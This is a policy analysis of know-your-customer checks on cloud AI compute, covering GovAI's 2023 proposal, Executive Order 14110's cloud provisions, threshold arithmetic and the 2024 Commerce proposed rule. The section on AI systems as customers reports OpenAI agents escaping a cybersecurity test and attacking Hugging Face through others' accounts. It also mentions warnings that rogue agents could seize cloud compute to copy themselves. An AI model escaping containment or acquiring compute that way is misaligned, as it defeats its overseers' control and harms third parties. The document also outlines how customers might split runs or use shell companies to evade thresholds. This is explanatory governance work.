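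Some of the purchases were small. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on access to A100 and H100 chips through AWS. The Financial Times later found that a server with eight A100s cost about $10 an hour in the United States. At that price, $28,000 would rent one server for less than four months. Zhejiang Lab, which was developing its own language model, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS services but told Reuters it had not gone ahead.

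A much larger tender came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips, enough for serious training. A computing center in Hefei won the contract, but Reuters could not find out which cloud provider was involved. The tenders therefore confirm that Chinese organizations used an American cloud to access controlled chips, but not that any of them trained a large model there.

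The same Financial Times report found that Chinese data centers charged only about $6 an hour for eight A100s, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. If the chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, Chinese developers would not have saved money by renting A100s from an American cloud, though they might still have wanted newer chips or more of them in one place.

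Demand for computing abroad grew after Washington tightened controls in April 2025 on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese AI labs shifted steadily toward leasing clusters of advanced Nvidia chips from non-Chinese operators outside China, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by TechSpot. An executive at a Singapore data center company called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and a legal way to use it. Customer checks that applied only to American providers would not cover leases with non-American companies.

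## GovAI's proposal of October 2023

On 20 October 2023, ten days before President Biden signed his executive order on AI, Egan and Heim published a plan for customer checks on AI compute that was much more detailed than any of that year's earlier proposals. They wanted the US government to require cloud companies to identify every customer, American or foreign, that rents enough compute to train a leading AI model. The companies would also report customers that looked dangerous.

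### An earlier call in Britain

Heim had helped make a shorter version of the argument earlier in 2023, after an expert panel published the UK's Future of Compute Review, which recommended public investment in computing power. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* criticised the review for spending only one short paragraph on the new risks of compute-heavy AI and recommending nothing to reduce them. Five people wrote the response, including Whittlestone, Avin, Heim and Markus Anderljung. Heim and Anderljung worked at GovAI, and another of the five worked at OpenAI.

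KYC checks were one of the group's four suggestions. Providers of "very large amounts of compute" could check customers against blacklists, or investigate whether the compute would help someone abuse human rights. The group expected this to affect only a handful of customers. It gave the idea one paragraph, and did not specify a threshold, a list of documents or a regulator. Egan and Heim's paper supplied these details.

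### Controlling access instead of sales

Egan and Heim preferred to control access to chips in American data centers because a provider can measure a customer's use and cut it off. A few chips shipped to a Chinese company may be harmless, but owners of such chips can later pool them into a large cluster, and the US government can't recall them.

In a comment to BIS that December, Heim and Egan conceded that the US government can punish illegal chip resales it discovers, and that future chips might have built-in limits on their use. They still considered cloud access easier to control, because a provider can keep checking who the user is and change the terms at any time.

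However, cutting off a customer doesn't undo the computing it has already done. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. A customer that loses access on day 80 of a 90-day run could download the latest copy and finish the work elsewhere.

The proposal was also meant to keep AI developers in American clouds, where the government could reach them through American law. This is one reason it was designed to affect few customers.

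### A threshold in total operations

The checks would start at a threshold measured in total operations. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. They expected the most dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest models, and they thought anyone who could pay for such a training run could also afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It might lower it if better algorithms produced the same abilities with less compute, or raise it if society became better at managing the risks.

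To see how a provider would apply such a threshold, suppose that a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 percent of that speed. The customer's total is then

10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

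Training GPT-4 probably took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The customer would therefore be well above the threshold.

The provider's invoice shows the 21.6 million chip-hours and the type of chip, and the manufacturer publishes the chip's speed, so the only assumption in this calculation is the 40 percent. At 40 percent, an hour on one H100 is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ equals roughly 14 million H100-hours. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. This customer would trigger them on the 30th and 47th days and cross the threshold on the 59th.

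A rule would have to specify the assumptions providers use. If the provider assumed that the chips always ran at full speed, the customer would cross the threshold on the 24th day. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet also lists 1,979 trillion operations per second, double the figure above, for a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Two honest providers could therefore reach totals for the same customer that differ by a factor of five.

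The invoice also can't show what the customer did with the chips. Egan and Heim noted that developers run many experiments before and alongside the final training run, so total use may be two to four times the compute of the final run. The final run in the example might then have used only 0.8 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than GPT-4's training. Or the customer might have trained nothing and used the chips for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. A provider can use billing records to identify which customers to question, and Egan and Heim proposed further checks to find out how those customers used the chips.

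### What providers would check and report

A customer near the threshold would have to give the provider its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and articles of association, and the names of its directors and senior managers. The provider would also collect the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identification number for key staff and every beneficial owner. It would verify all this against domestic and foreign government registers. Egan and Heim expected most companies to have the information ready because their banks already ask for it.

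The customer would also describe in general terms what the compute was for, and the provider would look into anyone the customer sublet it to. The provider would then watch for changes, such as an order much larger than the stated project needs, or signs that a customer that said it was serving users is training a model.

The appendix to Heim and Egan's comment explains how a provider might tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users. Training uses thousands of chips in one cluster, where they work in step and mostly exchange data with each other. A company that serves users can spread the work over several data centers. It sends a steady stream of data to many outside addresses, and its demand falls at night. Amazon Web Services and other providers already detect cryptocurrency mining on rented machines, so some monitoring of this kind is possible.

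The proposal says the scheme would not require access to customers' code, data or "system-level insights". That is true of the size of an order and the type of cluster. But some of the signs in the appendix, such as how a chip uses its memory and which small programs it runs, are system-level information, so a rule that relied on them would give up part of the promised privacy. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look inside the customer's machine.

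Providers would report customers that matched a government profile of "high-risk" entities. Possible factors included:

- a place on the US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods
- owners, directors or board members with significant ties to a country of concern
- internet addresses in such a country, or large flows of data to or from it
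- unclear sources of funding
- a request for far more compute than today's leading models use.

The last factor would flag OpenAI or Google whenever it rented machines for a much larger model. GovAI may have intended this, since it hoped to warn the government of sudden advances, but that is a different purpose from finding hostile customers. The factor on personal ties is vague, so a provider that feared a penalty would probably report many doubtful cases, which officials would have to sort through.

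Egan and Heim also wanted the Commerce Department to require providers to get a license before selling above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List. If Congress or the president later made AI companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, providers could confirm compliance before granting access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes much further, making KYC part of a system for pausing frontier AI development worldwide, in which only approved users could get above-threshold compute. The customer records Egan and Heim proposed would be useful for either purpose.

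### A unit in the Commerce Department, and partners abroad

A new unit in the Commerce Department would write the rules with industry and enforce them. It would draw on BIS, on FinCEN's experience with banks and on outside researchers. Egan and Heim worried that officials would know much less about computing than the companies they regulated. They thought Microsoft's support for KYC was helpful, but that the government needed independent expertise to keep industry from capturing the regulator.

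Under the proposal, the unit could order a provider to suspend a customer, fine companies that deliberately broke the rules and carry out spot checks. The proposal also suggested rewards for employees who reported violations. It called for real penalties from the start because banks had at first neglected their own reporting duties.

Egan and Heim turned to the 2021 cyber order for legal authority. The White House had promised in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 to carry out that order. They proposed a combined scheme, with light checks on all IaaS customers and thorough checks on those above the compute threshold. If the 2021 order did not give enough authority, the president could sign a new one.

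The proposal did not mention that the 2021 order covers only foreign customers. A new order based on the same emergency powers would have had the same limit, so the government would have needed another legal basis to apply the scheme to American developers.

American rules could reach much of the world at first. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run, and wrote that American technology companies owned most of them. The wide range reflected how little was known, and they hoped KYC would help narrow it. But in the longer run, strict American rules could send customers to countries with weaker ones. They later added that US companies might transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners to escape regulation.

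The paper therefore recommended talks with allies, beginning with places that host many data centers, such as Europe and Japan. Later, an international body could set common standards, as the Financial Action Task Force does for rules against money laundering. The United States could also threaten to withhold chips from countries and companies that refused to cooperate, though the paper argued that a scheme built on goodwill would work better.

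### Splitting a run among providers

The most obvious way to avoid the checks is structuring, which means splitting work among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim expected a provider to notice when one customer used several accounts, because providers already look for customers who do this to get around their terms of service. But when a customer splits its work among several providers, none of them sees the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such gaps as the main limitation of billing records.

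Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed, so splitting a run between two companies' data centers at once would make it slower and harder to manage. That gives some protection against customers who try to stay under the threshold this way. But the customer in the example could use two providers one after the other, training for 45 days at the first, saving the model and finishing it in 45 days at the second. Each provider would count about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 77 percent of the threshold, so both would get the first warning but not the second.

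To detect customers who split their work among providers, Heim and Egan suggested that providers compare their customer lists through private set intersection, a cryptographic method by which two companies can find the names that appear on both lists without revealing the others. In their comment to BIS, they proposed using it for customers close to the threshold. They also wanted the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on how much compute providers had sold to each region. A jump in small rentals from China, for example, might mean that developers there were splitting their work.

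Comparing names across providers works only if the customer uses the same name at each. The thorough checks begin near the threshold, so a customer that stays well below it at each provider could register through two shell companies and avoid a match. Light checks on every account, as in the combined scheme, would make this harder. The proposal also relied on the federal register of company owners, but the Treasury has since exempted American companies from it. That leaves the government's own spot checks, which are practical only while few customers rent this much compute.

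Antitrust law is another problem because it limits the business information that competitors may exchange. Egan and Heim pointed to a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They asked the agencies for similar guidance on compute and thought Congress could also protect such sharing by law. The 2014 statement is only partly reassuring, because a report on a cyber threat describes an attack, while a list of who rents thousands of chips names the customers that providers compete for. If each provider reported only to the government, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, but officials would have to match customers across providers.

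### Companies with their own chips

Developers that train models on their own machines have no cloud provider to check them. Egan and Heim defined "compute provider" loosely enough that the scheme might later include these developers, as well as chip sellers. They thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to keep the same records on their internal use of compute. But they left the details to later research and said the government would probably need additional authority.

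Checks on cloud customers would have missed the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. xAI trained that model, Grok-3, in its own data center and released it in February 2025.

### Better algorithms and cheaper compute

As algorithms improve, developers can eventually match GPT-4 with less compute than OpenAI used, and a fixed threshold will miss their models. GovAI therefore proposed reviewing the threshold regularly and lowering it if necessary.

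Growing data centers, by contrast, are a reason to raise the threshold. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated how many runs of that size one site could complete in a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Keeping the threshold at GPT-4's level or lowering it would therefore subject more and more ordinary companies to the checks, while raising it would miss efficient models. Regular reviews let officials choose between these errors but not avoid both.

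According to the proposal's appendix, few customers will be anywhere near the threshold, because most will use either much less compute or much more. The warning levels would then work well. But Epoch AI's list of large models includes one from the Saudi oil company Aramco at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at about 1.6 × 10²⁵. These are rough estimates for individual models, not for their developers' total cloud use. Still, they amount to 55 and 80 percent of a threshold at GPT-4's level, so there were models in the range just below it.

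Egan and Heim accepted that no sensible threshold would catch every dangerous model. They left some small, specialized models, which already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, to other safeguards. They also set aside inference, an omission that matters more now that developers improve a model's answers by using more compute each time someone uses it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers having cloud providers look for unusual inference use, but doubts that misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use.

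### AI systems as customers

In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagined an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain more compute to copy itself. They wanted providers to make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity, which would make it harder for a rogue AI system to open an account.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hyperdimensional's *On the loose* says the agents did not copy their weights or try to get replacement compute. Checks on new customers might not have stopped them, since Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that they used other people's accounts, including one customer's exposed connection at a compute provider.

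Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that the next rogue agents would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk*. He asked neoclouds to strengthen their cybersecurity but did not mention customer checks. The omission makes sense, because an agent that breaks in doesn't need an account.

Others have proposed identity checks for AI agents, though for different reasons. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which appeared before the July attack, would have businesses verify the credentials of agents that make significant transactions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would tie each agent to a legally responsible person. The libertarian Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* predicts more calls for KYC throughout the AI industry and opposes broad mandates as a threat to speech, innovation and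 privacy. There is no clear sign that anyone has revived Egan and Heim's concern that an AI system might rent compute for itself.

### The comment to the Commerce Department

When BIS revised its chip controls in October 2023, it asked what to do about foreign developers using controlled chips through IaaS. Heim and Egan replied on 15 December. By then, the 2023 AI order had set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reports on foreign customers who train large models, and Heim and Egan supported it. Two months earlier, they had suggested starting at GPT-4's estimated compute, about a fifth of that figure. The change meant that reporting would begin with the next generation of models instead of the leading models of 2023. Heim and Egan called the new threshold "imperfect" but did not explain why they now preferred it.

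Heim and Egan also answered two objections from industry. The first was that compliance would be expensive, as it is in banking. They replied that banks have to check every customer, while only a few AI developers would come near 10²⁶ operations. The comparison is fair, though they did not estimate what their scheme would cost. The second objection was that providers already investigate their largest customers. They replied that companies under pressure to make a profit may do only what the law requires, and that a common rule would give the government consistent reports.

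On China, the proposal recommended restricting only organizations on the Entity List, and only when their use exceeded the threshold. It opposed banning whole countries for the time being because existing models had not yet proved to be a serious national security risk. It argued that American developers would probably build the next generation first and that the AI order required them to share their safety test results with the government, which would then see a danger in time and could quickly cut off more customers. This plan depended on the United States staying ahead and on the government continuing to receive the test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

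The restriction would also have had little immediate effect. iFlytek, the blacklisted company that was reportedly renting A100s, could have kept renting them until its use reached 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan estimated that this much compute would cost at least $350 million.

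## The cloud provisions of Executive Order 14110 and where they came from

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order dealt with other subjects, but two subsections of section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to write rules for American cloud providers. Under subsection (c), providers would have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model, and under subsection (d), they would have to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Both built on the 2021 cyber order, which already called for identity checks on foreign customers but did not mention AI models or require resellers to check identities.

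### Reports on foreign customers

President Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a reporting rule for cloud providers. They would have to report any deal with a foreign customer for training a large AI model that might be useful for malicious hacking. Each report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run, and the department could ask for more information. The order did not require providers to refuse the customer or delay the work.

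A provider can report only the training runs it recognizes, and the order included no method for distinguishing training from heavy use of a finished model.

The order regulated foreign resellers through their American suppliers. The Commerce Department can't easily fine a company in Malaysia that has no American office, but it can fine the American provider whose capacity that company sells. So a provider would have to bar foreign resellers from selling its products unless they reported every training run by a foreign customer. The provider would then pass the reports on to the department. A reseller would lose its supply if it refused to report, but might keep it by filing false reports, because the provider often doesn't know who the reseller's customers are.

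### Identity checks by foreign resellers

The department had 180 days to propose the rule in subsection (d), which covers far more customers. It applies to any foreign person who gets an account from a foreign reseller, even someone who only wants to host a website. American providers would have to "ensure" that their resellers verified these customers' identities.

Resellers would have to keep much the same records as under the 2021 cyber order, though the new list leaves out the national identification number. They would also have to limit outsiders' access to the records. As in 2021, the Secretary of Commerce could grant exemptions and had to consider the burden.

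Subsection (e) let the department use all the president's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for these two tasks. It could, for instance, have providers collect proof of verification from their resellers. In his message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, Biden presented both subsections as a response to the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The reports on AI training therefore had the same legal basis as the 2021 order and, like that order, could cover only foreign customers.

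The first deadline fell on Sunday, 28 January 2024. The next day, the department published a single proposal for both subsections, almost three months before the second deadline.

### Reports from developers about themselves

People often confuse the cloud provisions with the better-known subsection (a), which told the Commerce Department to make AI developers report on their own work. Subsection (a) covered "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control.

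These developers would have to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against theft or sabotage
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior.

Until the government wrote guidance on such tests, developers had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events and the model's ability to copy itself. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster, including cloud companies, also had to report its location and total computing power. This requirement did not cover information about cloud companies' customers.

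The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defense. The act is not limited to foreigners.

| Subsection | Who reports or checks | On whom or what | Legal basis | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a) | AI developers and owners of large clusters | Their own models and clusters | Defense Production Act | Require reports by 28 January 2024 |
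| 4.2(c) | US cloud providers, and foreign resellers through them | Foreign customers that train large models | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Propose rule by 28 January 2024 |
| 4.2(d) | Foreign resellers, under pressure from US providers | All their foreign customers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Propose rule by 27 April 2024 |

Suppose an American startup and a French one both train very large models on Amazon's cloud. Amazon would report the French company under subsection (c). The American company would have to report itself under subsection (a), and if it didn't, the government would not find out from Amazon. Egan and Heim had wanted providers to check both companies.

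The two kinds of report are easy to confuse partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote proposed rules for both. It proposed the rule for cloud providers in January 2024 and the rule for developers and clusters on 9 September, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The September proposal would have made reporting under subsection (a) quarterly for anyone who trained a model or acquired a cluster above the thresholds. Covered companies would also have had to confirm when they had nothing to report, as AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) explains. The reports would have included the ownership and security of model weights and the results of safety tests, according to Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024).

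BIS planned to put these duties into its regulations on surveys of the defense industry, separate from the cloud rule. Comments on this proposal closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA still listed it as proposed in mid-November, and President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later.

### The interim test for a large model

The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models could be useful for malicious hacking. Until then, providers were to use a purely technical test. A model counted if training it took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations and the developer trained it on a cluster with all of these features:

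- the machines stand together in a single data center
- a network of over 100 gigabits per second connects them, directly or through other machines
- the cluster has "a theoretical maximum compute capacity" of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

Read literally, the last condition describes clusters of exactly 10²⁰ operations per second, but it must mean at least that much.

At the H100's 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster would need

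10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips.

If the chips reach 40 percent of their maximum speed in practice, the cluster takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.40 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds

to perform 10²⁶ operations, or about 29 days. With the older A100, whose maximum is 312 trillion operations per second, the cluster would need about 320,000 chips.

The order doesn't specify the precision of the arithmetic, which greatly affects how many chips it takes to reach the threshold. An H100 works twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so about 50,000 would be enough. If the provider also used Nvidia's figure for the mode that skips some zeros, the number would fall to about 25,000.

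A more serious weakness is that a model had to meet both conditions. A foreign customer with 50,000 H100s, counted at 16-bit precision, would need about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is as much computation as 100,000 chips would do in 29 days, but the provider would have nothing to report if the whole cluster had only those 50,000 chips. The customer could also divide a run between two sites, each below the cluster threshold, though this would make training slower. Subsection (b), which set the interim thresholds for developers, avoids the problem by treating models and clusters separately, so a developer would have had to report the same model whatever the size of the cluster.

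It is also unclear how the test applies when a customer rents part of a cluster. The test depends on how powerful the whole cluster is, not how much of it the customer uses. A customer who rented 20,000 chips for five months would seem to be covered if the chips were in a 100,000-chip cluster, but not if they were in a smaller one.

The test is also a weak indicator of hacking ability. It would cover a huge video-generation model but miss a smaller model trained specifically to break into computers. Compute was probably the best measure available, since a provider can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, but it measures general ability at best. For developers, subsection (b) also set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The cloud test had no equivalent, so a provider would not have had to report a foreign customer that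 trained such a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### How many models exceed 10²⁶ operations

When Biden signed the order, the threshold was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4. A year later, in October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* still listed no model believed to exceed it.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found two models that it estimated were above the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. It called the Opus 4 estimate speculative and thought the true figure was probably between 0.5 and 2 × 10²⁶, so Opus 4 may be below the threshold. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

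The real number is probably much higher than three, because developers often publish too little for anyone to estimate their compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a range from about 10 to 80 depending on investment and the number of competing developers. This projection includes only new training runs, so several products based on the same model count once. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used a different method and projected a median of 81 models by the end of 2028.

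Far fewer would have led to a report from a cloud provider. xAI and Anthropic are American, so subsection (c) would not have applied to Grok-3, Grok 4 or Claude Opus 4, wherever the companies trained them. The largest foreign model on Epoch's 2025 list was China's GLM-4-Plus, at roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third of the threshold. Under the interim test, providers might well have filed no reports in the first year and a half. That would have kept costs low, but the government would have learned almost nothing about foreign AI development from the requirement, except that no customer had come near the threshold.

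### What officials already wanted in 2023

Officials had wanted identity checks since 2021, and subsection (d) repeats much of the wording of that year's cyber order, including its definitions of a foreign person and of IaaS. The main change is that resellers must do the checks too. Executive Order 14110 also resembles several think-tank proposals, and critics later accused think tanks of having written much of it, but the 2021 order is a simpler explanation for the identity checks.

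The Commerce Department was also working on the cloud rule before the AI order, despite the long public silence since 2021. In September 2023, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee approved a report on foreign hackers that criticized customer checks and that Amazon's security chief had helped write. By then, the department had been working for months on a proposed rule to carry out the 2021 order, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*.

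The checks also had strong supporters among cybersecurity officials. The Record describes Chris Inglis, the former national cyber director, as a champion of the idea, and reports that officials kept it in the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 despite heavy pressure from industry. Their reasons had to do with hackers, and they didn't need think tanks concerned about AI to persuade them.

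This doesn't explain subsection (c), because the 2021 order didn't require reports on training runs or set a compute threshold. The White House could have drawn on several sources for these provisions. Microsoft had suggested in May 2023 that data centers report large uses of compute that looked like training runs. In June, Schneider, Fist and Heim had proposed stricter checks for customers who use more chips. Egan and Heim published their plan only ten days before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. White House staff may have seen a draft or heard the ideas in conversation, but there seems to be no public evidence that they did.

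The differences also suggest that the White House did not copy Egan and Heim, who wanted a threshold at GPT-4's level, checks on Americans as well as foreigners, reports on suspicious customers and a power to suspend service. Subsection (c) includes none of these.

Microsoft is also an awkward source. It had asked for licensing and customer checks, but it had a representative on the advisory committee, which unanimously adopted the recommendations in the committee's report. Those recommendations included a new task force on security practices and did not simply reject customer checks. Microsoft's own plan was mainly about AI, and its support for checks there did not mean that it wanted the cybersecurity rule in the form the department was preparing.

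### RAND and the drafting of the order

The best evidence of think-tank influence concerns RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government. On 19 September 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott asked a Senate subcommittee for six measures in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). One would require owners of large computing clusters to report them to the government, secure them and check the identity of anyone who ran a very large computation on them. Another would require developers to protect powerful models from theft, a requirement he thought could start at 10²⁶ operations.

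The same number appeared in the order 41 days later. Alstott's was the only proposal described so far that had used it. The reports on clusters in subsection (a) also look much like his first measure.

The cloud provisions match RAND's proposals less closely. Alstott wanted customer checks for everyone, but the order's checks cover only foreigners. His example was a cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips, about a tenth of the size in the order's test if the chips are H100s. His testimony also does not mention foreign resellers. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, made an earlier and vaguer proposal to the Senate in March 2023. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he said the government should consider tracking where AI hardware goes and what people use it for, but he did not mention checks by cloud providers.

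RAND has acknowledged some role in the order. In December 2023, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4. Senator Ted Cruz repeated this in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released the following September. According to the letter, Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND was helping to draft the order, while a RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was the committee's senior Republican and strongly opposed the order, but here he mostly cited published reporting and RAND's own statements.

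The dispute over whether RAND supplied drafts or recommendations has limited bearing on the cloud provisions, because Cruz's account of the Politico report does not tie RAND to subsections (c) and (d) in particular. Section 4 also covers critical infrastructure, chemical and biological weapons and DNA synthesis, so RAND could have had a large role in section 4 without having one in those subsections.

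The order takes up most of the subjects of Alstott's six recommendations, but usually in a weaker form, so Cruz's further claim that it "captures all six" is too strong. Alstott wanted an independent assessment of whether a powerful model threatened national security, with the possibility of holding back its release, but section 4.2 only makes developers hand over their own test results. He wanted companies to maintain good security, but the order has them describe whatever security they have. He also wanted mandatory screening for makers of synthetic DNA, which section 4.4 only tells officials to "encourage".

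If RAND was already helping with the order in September, Alstott's testimony can't show where the threshold came from. RAND may have suggested 10²⁶ to the White House, or Alstott may have taken it from someone else's draft. It is also an obvious round number to choose for a threshold a few times higher than any existing model. My best guess is that RAND influenced the thresholds, which the cloud test shares with the rules for developers, and had much less to do with the rest of the cloud provisions.

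### Staff, funders and the replies

People also moved between the think tanks and the White House. Alstott and Matheny, the founding director of CSET, both worked on technology policy at the National Security Council before joining RAND. While Matheny served in the Biden White House, from March 2021 to June 2022, he brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown University, which houses CSET, kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. The law allowing such staff loans exists to help agencies hire specialists.

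These careers show that think-tank researchers had easy access to the people who wrote AI policy, but they are little evidence of who wrote the cloud provisions. The Washington Examiner connects Buchanan mainly with chip export controls and does not mention reports from cloud providers. CSET's own 2023 work on cloud computing was cautious and advised against banning Chinese users under the existing regulations.

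Critics were more troubled by the funding of CSET and RAND. CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that got most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. When Anthropic first raised money, in 2021, Moskovitz was among its major investors. Cruz wrote in his letter that Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks, and that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. Cruz argued that the order would benefit established AI companies by discouraging new competitors.

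Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, so he was wrong to call it "the charitable arm of these AI companies". But the conflict of interest was real and deserved attention. Moskovitz later moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a grant doesn't prove that the donor dictated anyone's views. This is a fair reply to the charge that funders gave orders, but it doesn't address the milder complaint that rich donors can decide which experts have the time and salary to advise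 the government.

The charge of self-interest is also weaker for the cloud provisions than for the rest of section 4.2. Anthropic would have had to report its own large models under subsection (a), while subsection (c) would have put the work on cloud companies and covered only foreign developers. Anthropic might have gained a little if foreign rivals found American clouds less attractive. But Amazon, which had announced a large investment in Anthropic in September 2023, was a leading opponent of customer checks.

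Some think-tank researchers saw the provisions as a first step. Tim Fist of CNAS said in December 2023 that customer checks above a compute threshold were "almost certainly a good idea", because they would show how big a problem foreign use of American clouds was. *Lawmakers Hear Support for Expanding Authority to Control China's Access* (Baksh, 2023) reports that Fist considered such checks an important precursor to export controls on cloud access.

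## The 2024 proposed rule: identifying cloud customers

The Commerce Department's proposed rule of 29 January 2024 would have required every American IaaS provider to write and follow a customer identification program (CIP) to find out which customers are foreign and verify their identities. It also covered foreign resellers, special measures and penalties, and would have separately required providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

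In the document's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained its plans, estimated the costs and asked for comments. Only the regulatory text at the end would have become law. The two conflict in several places, and the regulatory text would normally prevail.

### Opening an account

Suppose a small software company registered in Delaware applies for a cloud account. Two Americans each own 30 percent of it, and a Brazilian who lives in São Paulo owns the other 40 percent.

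The provider first has to find out whether the company and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is any individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. The company is a US person because it is organized under American law, but its Brazilian owner is not, so the rule covers the account. This narrows the gap that the 2021 cyber order left for American companies with foreign owners.

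Five foreigners could still avoid the 25 percent test by owning 20 percent each. One of them might meet the control test, but the department did not define substantial control and asked for comments on what it should mean. Anyone in the United States counts as a US person, so if the Brazilian owner moved to Miami, the account would fall outside the rule.

Before opening the account, the provider would have to collect from any foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner most of the details listed in the 2021 order: name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer uses the account. The proposal added the places where the customer will use the service. A company would also have to give every name it does business under, the country or state under whose laws it exists and the names of its beneficial owners.

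The provider can't collect the IP addresses before the account exists, so the department must have meant that the provider would record them while the customer uses the account. The proposal dropped the national identification number, which the 2021 order had included. After reading the public comments, the department decided that verifying these numbers was unnecessary and too burdensome.

### What Americans would have to show

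According to the preamble, providers would collect this minimum set of data from all customers, but the regulatory text requires it only from foreigners. Even under the text, providers would need some identifying information from every applicant to decide who is American, and they would have to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be.

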